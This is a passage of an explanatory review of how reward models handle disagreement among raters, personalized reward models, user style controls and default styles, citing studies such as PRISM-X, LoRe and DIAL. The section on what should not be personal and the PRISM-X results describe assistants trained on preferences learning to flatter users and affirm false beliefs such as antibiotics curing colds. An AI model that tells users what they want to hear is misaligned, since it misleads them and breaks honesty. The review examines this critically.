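The single-score models did no better than chance at identifying divided pairs. Training on every vote didn't help, although it has the same optimum as soft labels for any one pair. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a model's score gaps tended to be larger on divided pairs, so if anything it predicted a clearer preference on them.

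The new mean-and-variance model detected divided pairs better than chance without losing accuracy. The category model detected them best but was about two points less accurate than the Bradley–Terry models. The earlier method's low accuracy may be due to how Zhang and colleagues set it up, since it was about as accurate as standard training in Siththaranjan and colleagues' own tests on different data.

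An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest. If 150 of 1,000 pairs sharply divided raters, and the scores for divided and agreed pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 57 of the divided pairs would also flag about 170 of the others. Only a quarter of the flagged pairs would be divided. If about 15% of the 500 HelpSteer2 test pairs were sharply divided, as in the whole dataset, the AUROC's margin of error is around 0.07, so the category model's lead over the mean-and-variance model could be due to chance.

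The diffusion model doesn't seem to have made disagreement much easier to detect. Wang and colleagues checked how often its sampled scores for an answer fell into separate groups. This happened for 37.6% of answers whose human helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, and for 55.5% of answers whose ratings were two or more points apart. Used as a yes-or-no test of disagreement, this grouping would have an AUROC of about 0.59. The task differs from the earlier one because it concerns single answers instead of pairs.

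The diffusion model's predicted spreads were closer to the real ratings than those of a simple baseline that gave every answer the dataset's overall mix of scores. For helpfulness, ratings would have to move by 0.80 points on average to turn the predicted spread into the real one, compared with 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on this measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse on two others. Most answers had only three to five raters, so the real spread is itself a rough estimate.

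The predictions can still help a developer decide when to trust a reward model. The diffusion model's accuracy on one test of helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the researchers left out the 30% of comparisons where its scores overlapped most. A developer could have people judge the left-out comparisons instead.

### Choosing a jury

A predicted spread shows how many raters would dislike an answer, but not who they are. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, keep that information by predicting the verdict of each individual rater. They tested the method on social media comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, not on assistants' answers. It works as follows:

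1. A model learns to predict each rater's score from the comment, the rater's identity and characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation.
2. The developer chooses the composition of a jury, for example six women and six men.
3. The system picks raters at random to fill the seats, predicts each one's score for a new comment, and averages the scores.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the verdict of the median jury, along with how much the juries varied.

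The dataset had 107,620 comments with five ratings each. When predicting an individual's rating of a new comment, the model was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. A version given only the rater's demographic groups was off by 0.81. About 70% of the improvement came from learning about the individual, which fits the earlier finding that gender is a weak predictor of who wants a polite assistant. The model also predicted the average rating of ten-person panels better than the standard classifier, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41.

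Gordon and colleagues then asked people who moderate online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. In the original dataset, 74% of the raters were White. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as large in the moderators' juries, which changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore matters, but these results don't show that the new verdicts were better.

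Gordon and colleagues make the developer responsible for choosing the jury. In their example, the owner of a news-sharing site brings in members of her community to agree on one. Ordinary training also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data, so choosing one openly is an improvement. But a developer who can try different juries can also keep trying until one gives the verdict they wanted. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse a decision. The researchers meant this to show how much a verdict depends on the jury, but it would also help someone rig the jury.

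For an assistant's default tone or length, the people who will read its answers have the best claim to seats on the jury, roughly in proportion to how much they use it. The developer should publish the jury's composition and settle it before seeing the verdicts.

Even a well-chosen jury can't satisfy both camps with a single verdict. A site needs a single verdict on whether a comment is toxic because it either removes the comment or leaves it up for everyone, but an assistant can write short answers for some users and long ones for others. Personalized reward models allow this by, in effect, making the user who asked the only juror.

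### Taste or error?

A predicted spread of scores, like a split vote, doesn't show why raters disagree. Scores of 1 and 5 could come from a joke that divides people or from a mistake that only half the raters noticed. In the diffusion experiment, the share of answers with separate groups of scores rose from 37.6% to 54.7% as human disagreement about correctness increased, almost exactly as it did for helpfulness.

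Zhang and colleagues used their category model to rank prompts in WildBench, a collection of real requests to assistants, by how divisive their answers were. They read the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21, some answers complied and others refused, and in 8 the request was ambiguous, so a developer shouldn't treat all 50 as differences in taste.

The developer also has to decide how to train on a spread, because the usual training method needs one number for each answer. Using the mean discards the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead tried a very low percentile, which scores an answer roughly as its harshest raters would. Half of their training comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish them. They tested the approach on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer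 above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for a category model using the first percentile. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

That caution makes sense when some raters object because an answer is dangerous. Applied to taste, it would train the assistant to drop every joke that a few people dislike, even for users who enjoy them. It can also penalise a correct answer if a minority of raters believe a myth about a medicine, because the correct answer will have some low scores in its spread, while a vague answer that offends nobody will not.

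## Can a reward model learn one person's taste?

A personalized reward model scores answers for one user, based on that user's past choices. No single user makes enough choices to train a whole reward model, so the main designs train most of the model on everyone's choices and only a small part on each user's.

### Four ways to represent a user

One design learns a set of features that all users share and gives each user personal weights on them:

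r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ(x, y) is a short list of feature scores, and w_u is user u's list of weights. The dot means multiplying each feature score by its weight and adding up the results. LoRe and PReF both use this formula. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a language model's internal representation of each answer and learns to turn it into several scores instead of one. It learns the features together with all the training users' weights. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and finds the weights that make the user's few choices most probable. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

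As an example, take three features with invented scores:

| Answer | Brevity | Formality | Friendliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short and formal | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Short and chatty | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Long and formal | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Long and chatty | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A new user likes short, formal answers. She first picks a short formal answer over a long chatty one. The weights that best fit this choice are entirely on brevity, because the two answers differ more in brevity than in formality. Next, she picks the short formal answer over a short chatty one. Both answers are short, so the best-fitting weights shift entirely to formality. Finally, she picks the short formal answer over a long formal one, and the weights end up split about evenly between brevity and formality.

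Her scores for the four answers are now roughly 3.5, 2, 1.5 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she would choose a short chatty answer over a long formal one about 60% of the time, although she has never made that comparison. For a user with all the weight on friendliness, the figure would be 98%.

The features in a real model have no names, since training finds the scores that best predict people's choices. Because weights can't be negative, no set of weights on these three features could represent a user who likes long answers.

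Variational Preference Learning (VPL) replaces the weights with a hidden vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the user's past choices. The reward model takes this vector and the answer as inputs. After the three choices above, the network should produce a vector close to those of earlier users who liked short, formal answers. This is quick because VPL doesn't have to search for the new user's weights. Lee and colleagues timed the step at 0.2 milliseconds for VPL and 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF, not counting the time a language model needs to read the choices.

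PAL describes each user as a mixture of prototype users. Each prototype has an ideal point in a space where similar answers lie close together. If one prototype likes short, formal answers and another likes long, chatty ones, a user might be 90% the first and 10% the second. Her ideal point then lies near the first prototype's, and PAL gives high scores to answers close to her point.

SynthesizeMe describes a user's taste in words instead of numbers. A language model reads the user's choices and writes a persona, such as "prefers brief answers in a formal register", which an LLM judge uses to compare new answers. The user could read and correct this persona, which would be hard to do with a vector.

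### How little a few choices reveal

Three choices were enough in the example because the user was perfectly consistent and the answers differed only in the three features. Real choices are much less informative. If a user picks the shorter answer in five of six comparisons, her observed rate is 83%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 36% to over 99%. Someone choosing by coin toss would have a 22% chance of picking the same kind of answer, shorter or longer, at least five times out of six.

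Six comparisons is a realistic number. Lee and colleagues note that PRISM's participants had only 5.7 conversations each on average, though each conversation contained several judgments. Ten times as many comparisons would narrow the interval a lot. If the user picked the shorter answer in 50 of 60, it would run from about 71% to 92%. But few people would sit through 60 comparisons about length, and learning their taste in formality, warmth and layout would take more.

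It therefore makes sense to start from what most people like and move away from it slowly. Suppose users pick the shorter answer 60% of the time, and the developer gives this average the weight of ten comparisons. If one user picks the shorter answer in five of six comparisons, the estimate for that user is (6 + 5) / (10 + 6), or 69%. If the user picks it in 50 of 60, the estimate is (6 + 50) / (10 + 60), or 80%. The drawback is that a user with unusual tastes has to wait longer for the assistant to adapt.

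Lee and colleagues' own model, Variational Reward Factorization, applies this caution in a more elaborate way. It estimates a range of plausible tastes for each user and makes less confident predictions when that range is wide. The range is narrower for users who have made many consistent choices.

### Favourable results and stand-in users

Personalized reward models have produced some impressive results, but often the "users" were simulated or the researchers measured something other than which answers people liked.

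*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward model that sees a sample of somebody's writing and picks which of two new texts fits it better. The model was right 93.8% of the time for news articles and 94.6% for a mix of emails and essays. The standard test used only five authors, none of whom chose between answers. A text counted as preferred if the same author had written it, or if it was the author's text with up to six words swapped for synonyms. This is a good test of recognising a writing style, which would be useful for an assistant that drafts emails in the user's voice. But people don't necessarily want answers in the style they write in. For example, someone who sends chatty emails may want a formal answer about tax.

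*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real people's questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of what a good answer for that person should address. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. Annotators, who were not the people who had asked, rated how well each answer followed the rubric, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind about 1.5. The second kind also scored lower on helpfulness (4.3 to 4.55, against 4.89 to 4.97), so the two weren't quite equal in general quality, although the researchers say they differ only in how well they suit the person.

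The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in its best subject area, without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal rubrics and what people generally like, but the model may also have recognised features of its own writing. Among the smaller models the researchers trained, VPL beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by 6 to 10 percentage points in two of the three areas and lost by 1 point in the third, while PAL did no better than guessing. The dataset has only one question per user, so these scores show little about learning from a history of choices. The rubrics may also describe needs more than tastes.

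Another stand-in is overlap with the user's own text. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a language model write many candidate texts for each person, then trained a small model to pick the one whose wording was closest to what the person had actually written. The small model did this better than much larger general reward models on all nine datasets, but measuring overlap has the same limitation as the author test.

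Other favourable results come from simulated people. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, had a language model play students with different preferences, such as for proofs or worked examples. Each student asked 24 questions and chose between two answers to each. The researchers measured how far the answers shown fell short of the student's favourite. Their method, which learns from earlier students as well as the current one, removed 44–48% of the avoidable shortfall that came from showing random pairs. Even with a written description of someone's tastes, it is hard to predict that person's choice. When two of the researchers guessed which answers the described students would prefer, they agreed with each other only 69.6% of the time.

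Lee and colleagues tested several designs on simulated users and on PRISM's real participants. The table shows how often each model predicted the user's choice. The simulated users are the most varied of three groups.

| Reward model | Simulated users | Real people (PRISM) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, one score for everyone | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% |
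| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 95.3% | 61.8% |

Lee and colleagues' model beat the single shared score by 4.9 points on simulated users but only 1.7 points on real ones. The older designs did worse than the shared score on simulated users and about the same on real ones. PReF showed why this can happen, since its accuracy on the simulated users was 94.4% for those in its training data but only 81.1% for new ones.

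### Testing personal training on real people

The most direct test is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants again two years later and had them talk to four assistants without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM choices. The third was trained on the same choices, but with ten learned vectors for each user placed before the prompt. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt.

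In this experiment, the researchers trained personalized assistants directly on people's choices, without building a reward model first. But it addresses the same question of whether an assistant can learn enough from a person's past choices to serve them better.

| Assistant | First choice after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with unmodified | Extra amount people would pay per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
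| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 | $0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | $0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal vectors added another 1.46 points out of 100, a difference that is probably real but small. Their advantage in first choices fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The payments were hypothetical.

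Part of the improvement came from longer replies, which participants tended to prefer. After adjusting for length, the personally trained assistant still beat the unmodified one on all the main measures, while the pooled one lost more of its lead. This suggests the personal vectors captured something besides length. The poor result for descriptions in the prompt is weaker evidence, because those replies were shorter, the models were small, and the researchers hadn't optimised the prompts.

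Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. When the simulated participants held their own conversations, they ranked the four assistants in the same order as the real ones did. But they picked the real person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. This rose only to 40.1% when GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations. People's own rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for comparing assistants overall, but they are a poor way to test whether a model has learned an individual's taste.

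In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked directly for personal taste in reward models. They split each user's weights into a part shared by all users and a personal part. Setting all the personal parts to zero shows how much they contribute.

Their reward model predicted choices on Community Alignment, Meta's dataset from five countries, about 3 points more accurately than the general-purpose reward model they started from. Removing the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the shared part accounted for the whole gain. For new users, personal weights based on five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 choices gave no improvement over the shared weights. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's weights did.

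Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code formatted chosen answers as ordinary text and the rejected ones as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. When they fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. Bose and colleagues told them that the bug had affected the published figures.

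### Why is the gain so small?

Too few choices per person could plausibly explain the PRISM results, but the Community Alignment users in Eldagla and colleagues' study had a median of 225 preference pairs each. Even the 37 users with at least 250 pairs gained nothing from personal weights, so more data of the same kind may not be enough.

The models' representations of answers could also be too weak. Eldagla and colleagues used a fixed representation from a reward model that scores an answer the same way for every user, which may have lost some of the features people disagree about. To check their method, they planted opposite tastes in two groups of PRISM users. The method found them, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. But they planted the tastes in the same representation, so the check can't show whether the representation leaves out tastes that real people have. The researchers say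 that weaker or differently encoded preferences could still exist.

Tastes may also be mostly shared. If people want contradictory things, training an assistant on everyone's preferences together should make it worse for each person, but Kirk and colleagues saw no sign of this. The earlier finding that hardly anyone asks for less politeness also suggests shared tastes. But some participants disagreed about whether an assistant should seem human, and raters often prefer opposite answers because of length.

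PRISM was also poorly suited to studying taste in length, because its researchers had told the models to keep replies under 50 words. In most preference datasets, the two answers differ in content as well as style, so a user who prefers short answers will still choose a long one if the short one misses the point.

A small average gain can hide a large benefit for a minority. Suppose 80% of users like short answers, 20% like long ones, and everyone follows their own taste three times out of four. A model that predicts "short" for everyone is right 65% of the time, and one that knows each user's taste is right 75% of the time. If length decides one comparison in five, overall accuracy rises by just 2 points. But on those comparisons, accuracy for users who like long answers rises from 25% to 75%.

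The most likely explanation seems to be that strong personal tastes are fairly uncommon and these datasets rarely isolate them. To test this, researchers could show real users pairs of answers that contain the same information but differ in one feature, such as formality. They could fit personal weights to half of each user's choices, then compare how well those weights and another user's weights predict the other half. If the other user's weights worked equally well, personal reward models would add little for that feature.

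### What should not be personal

Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds and keeps choosing answers that say so. A personalized reward model that fits her choices will strongly reward agreement with her, and an assistant trained on it will tell her that antibiotics will help. More data makes this worse, because the model gets better at predicting what she likes to hear. A shared reward model gives some protection, since it also learns from people who know that antibiotics don't work on viruses.

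The weights a reward model learns for one user should cover tone and layout but not accuracy. The model can also learn that the user likes short answers, as long as it doesn't score an answer higher for leaving out a warning they need.

PRISM-X gives some reason to worry that both pooled and personal training can reward flattery. An automated grader rated the two fine-tuned assistants half a point more sycophantic, on a ten-point scale, than the two that weren't fine-tuned. Among replies of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Personal training could make flattery worse for the users who respond to it most, though the experiment didn't test this.

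A user may know more than the average rater. A pharmacist who keeps rejecting a popular but wrong dose gives the developer good evidence, but storing her correction only in her personal weights would leave other users with the wrong figure.

A harder problem is making sure that a personal weight affects only style. A feature that looks like friendliness may also include agreement, because the two often occur together in training data. Naming the features doesn't solve this, because a developer could easily mislabel one and let users change more than intended. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples of the same six concepts, then used each set to locate the concepts in the reward model's representation. The two sets gave similar results for formatting but opposing directions for repetition. It is safer to fit personal weights only to pairs of answers that make the same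 claims with the same confidence, because the user's choices then can't depend on which claims they like.

### Privacy

Fitting personal weights requires a record of what each user chose. A preference for short, formal answers isn't very sensitive, but the record used to infer it may include questions about an illness or a divorce. A developer that needs only a few style weights can delete the record after fitting them, but then it can't refit the weights when the features change. Users should also be able to see and reset what the assistant has learned about them. A written persona makes this easier, but it can also reveal personal details more plainly than a list of numbers would.

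Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate ways an assistant could learn their preferences on usefulness, comfort and user control. On a combined 100-point scale, methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the assistant averaged 74.2, and methods that infer preferences from other information averaged 52.5. Participants most favoured stating their preferences or rating answers, and least favoured the use of psychological characteristics or physiological responses. Chat history came in between because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

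## Should users set the style themselves?

In Kirk and colleagues' study, people preferred to tell an assistant what they like rather than have it infer this from other information. An assistant that takes requests is also easier to train. If 60 users want bullets and 40 want plain text, the assistant only has to learn to produce whichever layout a user requests. The developer doesn't have to find one layout that suits everybody or build a model that guesses which one each user prefers.

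### Training a model on labelled styles

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, describe a method that Nvidia developed for this:

1. People score answers on attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity, and a model learns to predict the scores.
2. That model scores a larger set of answers, including ones that nobody has rated.
3. A language model trains on the answers with their scores attached, such as "quality:6, humor:9", and learns what an answer with those scores looks like.
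4. The language model writes new answers with quality set to the maximum. The first model scores them, and they become training data for another round.

After training, the user picks the scores and the model writes an answer to match. Bad answers are useful in training because the model learns to associate them with low scores instead of copying them.

Dong and colleagues asked their model for a good way to spend a day. With humour set between 0 and 3, it listed activities. At 6, it added a reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!" But when they asked for a joke with the setting at 6 or below, it replied that it didn't know any. The setting had changed what the model would do as well as how it sounded, and someone who wants a serious manner may still want a joke on request.

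Wang and colleagues used the first HelpSteer dataset to add settings for verbosity and complexity. Turning up verbosity raised the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1, which is hardly enough to suit both a beginner and an expert.

The same model also had a setting for correctness, which the researchers normally kept at the maximum. Dong and colleagues suggest giving users control over only some attributes, mainly because of the toxicity setting. Users shouldn't control correctness either, since a parent who wants a shorter answer about a dose doesn't want a less accurate one.

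A model trained this way can still miss the requested scores. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used a second version of the method, which samples several answers to a prompt and trains the model towards those that fit the request. The target follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt, scores) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(scores | prompt, answer)

Suppose the model is twice as likely to write answer A as answer B, but A has a 10% chance of getting the requested verbosity score and B has an 80% chance. The retrained model should then write B four times as often as A.

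### Asking in words

Most people would rather type "be more formal" than choose a number, and models follow simple requests like this well. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), seven models used the requested tone more than 99% of the time, according to an LLM judge. This result shows only that the tone was present. A "friendly" answer can still be much friendlier than the user wanted.

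Models are worse at matching a requested length. *LongWeave* (2025) tested requests for texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most models followed the targets poorly, and they missed by more as the targets got longer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 consistently wrote much less than requested. These results may not apply when a user wants two sentences instead of ten.

"Keep it short" is also vague. *DIAL* (2026) illustrates this with a user who asks for a short explanation of vaccines, gets the two words "Immune training", and has to complain that it's too short. The paper's solution is a dial for how strongly the model follows an instruction. It starts from the model's probabilities for the next word, with and without the instruction:

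P(next word) ∝ P(without instruction)^(1 − α) × P(with instruction)^α

At α = 1, the model behaves as if the user had typed the instruction. Lower values weaken the instruction and higher values exaggerate it. Suppose a model has just finished a sentence, and its chance of stopping there is 20% without "keep it short" and 50% with it. The formula gives a 33% chance of stopping at α = 0.5 and an 80% chance at α = 2.

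Using the formula directly means running the model twice for every word. The researchers instead trained a small add-on to imitate the formula's results by adjusting the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. They tested it on seven personas left out of training, and LLM judges scored how strongly each one came through. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the score out of 100 was 12 with no instruction, 76 at α = 1 and 91 at α = 2. A written instruction scored 92.5, so the dial's advantage is that it offers levels in between. Asking a model in words to follow an instruction at a numbered level didn't give the same fine control.

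Adjusting activations isn't a good replacement for written instructions. On a test of checkable requests, such as answering in a particular format, Gemma followed 73% of prompts when it was given written instructions, at most 54% when only its activations were adjusted, and 77% with both. Combining written instructions with strongly adjusted activations made another model worse at following requests about the whole answer, including its length and format.

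Older activation methods did much worse than written instructions. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes building a separate control channel into a model from the start of training. The paper reports stronger control than prompting gives on comparable open models, but its larger model has only about 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would help a commercial assistant.

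### Does the style last?

A user who asks for a brisk tone shouldn't have to keep asking. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested whether models keep following a style instruction through a long conversation. They used 100 scripted conversations, each with 100 user messages, about entertainment, finance, mental health and medicine. They sent the same messages to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with no style instruction, with a standing instruction to be sarcastic, and with a standing instruction to be cold, which meant helpful but impersonal, without empathy or flattery. An LLM judge scored the 90,000 replies.

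Both styles drifted back towards the models' usual manner. The simulated user's messages were fixed in advance, but a real user could object when the warmth returned. Newer models may also hold a style better. The drift still matters because someone discussing a diagnosis may have good reasons to want information without sympathy. Reani and colleagues distinguish blocking a harmful persona, which protects people, from failing to sustain a harmless one, which only limits the user's choice.

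A developer could repeat the user's instruction before each reply, which would take some extra processing. The add-on in *DIAL* acts on every word, so its effect should fade less. *DIAL* reports an advantage in longer conversations, although the add-on was trained only on single replies.

### Does changing the style change the accuracy?

There is little direct evidence on this. *LongWeave* found no direct correlation between the length of models' outputs and how well they did the tasks, but it compared different models, not one model at different length settings. Wang and colleagues reported length and reading level, but not errors, when they changed the HelpSteer settings.

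Changing an assistant's style may also make its answers less helpful or accurate, so the effects are worth checking. Answers that HelpSteer's raters scored as more verbose also tended to score somewhat higher on helpfulness (a correlation of 0.26), so a model trained on these ratings could learn to make its short answers slightly less helpful. Setting helpfulness separately should reduce this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their models made more errors after being trained to be warm.

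Training explicitly on correctness also seems to help. When Wang and colleagues removed the correctness scores from training, the model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 7.54 to 6.92 out of 10, while the reading level of its answers rose.

Developers can test whether style settings affect accuracy by asking the same factual questions at every setting. If a "friendly" preset gets more drug doses wrong than a "professional" one, the developer should fix the friendly preset before offering it.

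### What developers let users change

Products usually combine ready-made styles with a box for written instructions. In November 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT users presets including Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky and Efficient. It also began testing separate controls for how concise and warm answers are and how often they use emojis. Anthropic had introduced Concise, Formal and Explanatory styles for Claude a year earlier, and let users create their own from a writing sample.

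Both companies also publish rules about what a user can change. OpenAI's Model Spec lets tone, but not truthfulness, change without an explicit request. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets users ask for swearing or harsh feedback. They can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. But Claude should basically never lie to them, including white lies, so a user can choose how gently it criticises a short story but can't make it sincerely call a bad story good.

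The constitution doesn't count a persuasive essay as a lie if the user asked for one. In practice, this is fairly close to OpenAI's rule that users can explicitly ask for a one-sided argument. Both rules broadly follow the division between taste and substance.

Some instructions look like style settings but change the substance of an answer, so they need more care. One example in *DIAL* is "Do not give investment advice", where the possible answers range from "Yes, buy this stock" to declining to pick stocks. *DIAL* sensibly lets the company, not the user, control this setting.

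### Do people know what to ask for?

A user who chooses a style setting is predicting what they will like, and they can be wrong about whether they will enjoy "concise" answers for the next month.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare what people say they want with what they reward. Participants first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe, then scored up to four answers to each of their own opening prompts. The analysis covers 29,347 answers and 1,396 people.

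The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were meant to match the qualities in the survey, and the other five, including length and layout, were features the survey didn't cover. Length had the strongest association with ratings. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for the other features and the model that wrote them. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points per standard deviation, and refusal language with 2.1 fewer.

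People's stated priorities didn't predict which features they rewarded. When a stated priority was one standard deviation higher, the weight on the matching feature was only 0.09 points higher on average, which is indistinguishable from zero.

People may still know what they want, because the measures were crude. The one for factual answers, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words, and had almost no relationship with how factual people thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues also measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. On this measure, people who prioritised a quality tended to give higher ratings to models that others thought were strong on it, with an average effect of 0.93 points. But a developer can't easily turn a wish for "creative" answers into particular features of a text.

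Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This was also true when the researchers used only earlier conversations. People's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict the weight they gave to length.

The relationship is still loose. Someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a length weight about 6.2 points lower than someone who never asked, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. Someone who asked in only one conversation out of five would have a weight about 1.2 points lower and would probably still rate longer answers higher. PRISM's answers were short, with a median of 57 words, so a preference for the longer ones doesn't show that anyone wanted a page-long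 answer.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether knowing more about a person helped predict which of two answers they would rate higher. A model that treated everyone the same was right 65.8% of the time.

| What the researchers added or changed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
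| Personal weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| A better shared model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, or one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. The better shared model gained one in about 90. The 0.13-point gain is also uncertain, because the researchers tried twelve sources of information and didn't correct for testing that many.

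A developer who wants to predict ratings should therefore improve the shared model first. But the result is weaker evidence about whether users should have settings, because it measures how well people's comments predict their choices between answers that weren't tailored to them, not how much they would like an answer that followed their request. The researchers' rules also detected requests for shorter answers from only 7% of people and for longer ones from 24%, though the rules missed most requests, so the real figures are probably higher. A large benefit for those people could look small when averaged over everyone.

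The data also give a reason to let users state their preferences. The weight people put on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. Chen and colleagues couldn't reliably identify these people from about six conversations each, but users can ask for shorter answers themselves.

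Settings should therefore name things that people can see, such as length, lists and emojis. A preview would also help. *DIAL* suggests showing the same answer at several levels and letting the user pick, so that users compare actual texts instead of predicting what a word like "concise" will mean.

### When people leave the settings alone

Many users will never open a settings page. If 40 out of 100 users prefer plain text to the default bullets, and only 10 of them change the setting, the other 30 still get a layout they don't want. Those who feel most strongly are probably the most likely to change it, so the other 30 may not mind much. But some may hate bullets and not know the setting exists.

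Most people will get the default style, so the default matters more than any other setting. That is also a good reason not to rely on a settings page alone. When a user complains about bullet points, an assistant can treat the complaint as a request and offer to remember it.

### Choosing the default

The best default can be a style that only a minority of users prefer, because some mistakes are easier to fix than others. Suppose users who want a short answer waste 40 seconds reading a long one, while users who want a long answer spend 10 seconds asking for more when they get a short one. If 60 out of 100 users want long answers, a long default wastes 1,600 seconds in total and a short one wastes 600. The long default wastes less time only when more than 80% of users want long answers.

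This calculation works only if the short answer already includes any warning the reader needs, because people won't ask for a warning they don't know about.

The best length also depends on the question. In Chen and colleagues' data, people rewarded length more when their own prompt was longer and when the topic was controversial. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested 76 models on prompts for which a brief answer is ideal, and found that excess length differed substantially, even between highly capable models. A default that fits the length to the question is therefore better than a fixed word count, though harder to train.

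Developers can compare two defaults by randomly assigning them to new users and counting how many switch or ask for something different. Since dissatisfied users may do neither, developers can also show a random sample of users both versions and ask which they prefer.

### When to ask

An assistant could also ask about style before it answers. In the example where 60 users want long answers, asking all 100 users would take 800 seconds in total, at 8 seconds each, which is more than the 600 that the short default wastes. When a user has a quick question, it's better to answer first and let them ask for more.

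Asking makes more sense when a wrong guess would waste a lot of work or the assistant has little to go on. Someone who wants a 2,000-word speech will gladly take a few seconds to say whether it should be funny. Asking also makes more sense when the user's reply can be reused, because a user who says once that they dislike emojis shouldn't have to say it again. A request for a shorter answer is more ambiguous, since it might apply only to the current answer. The assistant should shorten that answer straight away, then ask whether to keep future ones short too.

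## How can taste and correctness be kept apart in one reward?

Even if users can choose an assistant's style, training still has to teach it that a short answer with the wrong dose is worse than a long one with the right dose. The usual training method needs a single number for each answer, so the developer has to decide how taste and correctness contribute to it. That requires separate labels for taste and correctness because, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, an overall verdict doesn't show what decided it.

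### Different instructions for different questions

A developer can ask raters separately whether the dose is right and which answer they would rather read, instead of asking which answer is better. These questions need different kinds of instruction. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls labelling "prescriptive" when raters apply a rule somebody else has written, and "descriptive" when they report their own views. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets fall between the two because their creators never chose one.

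To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the rater personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
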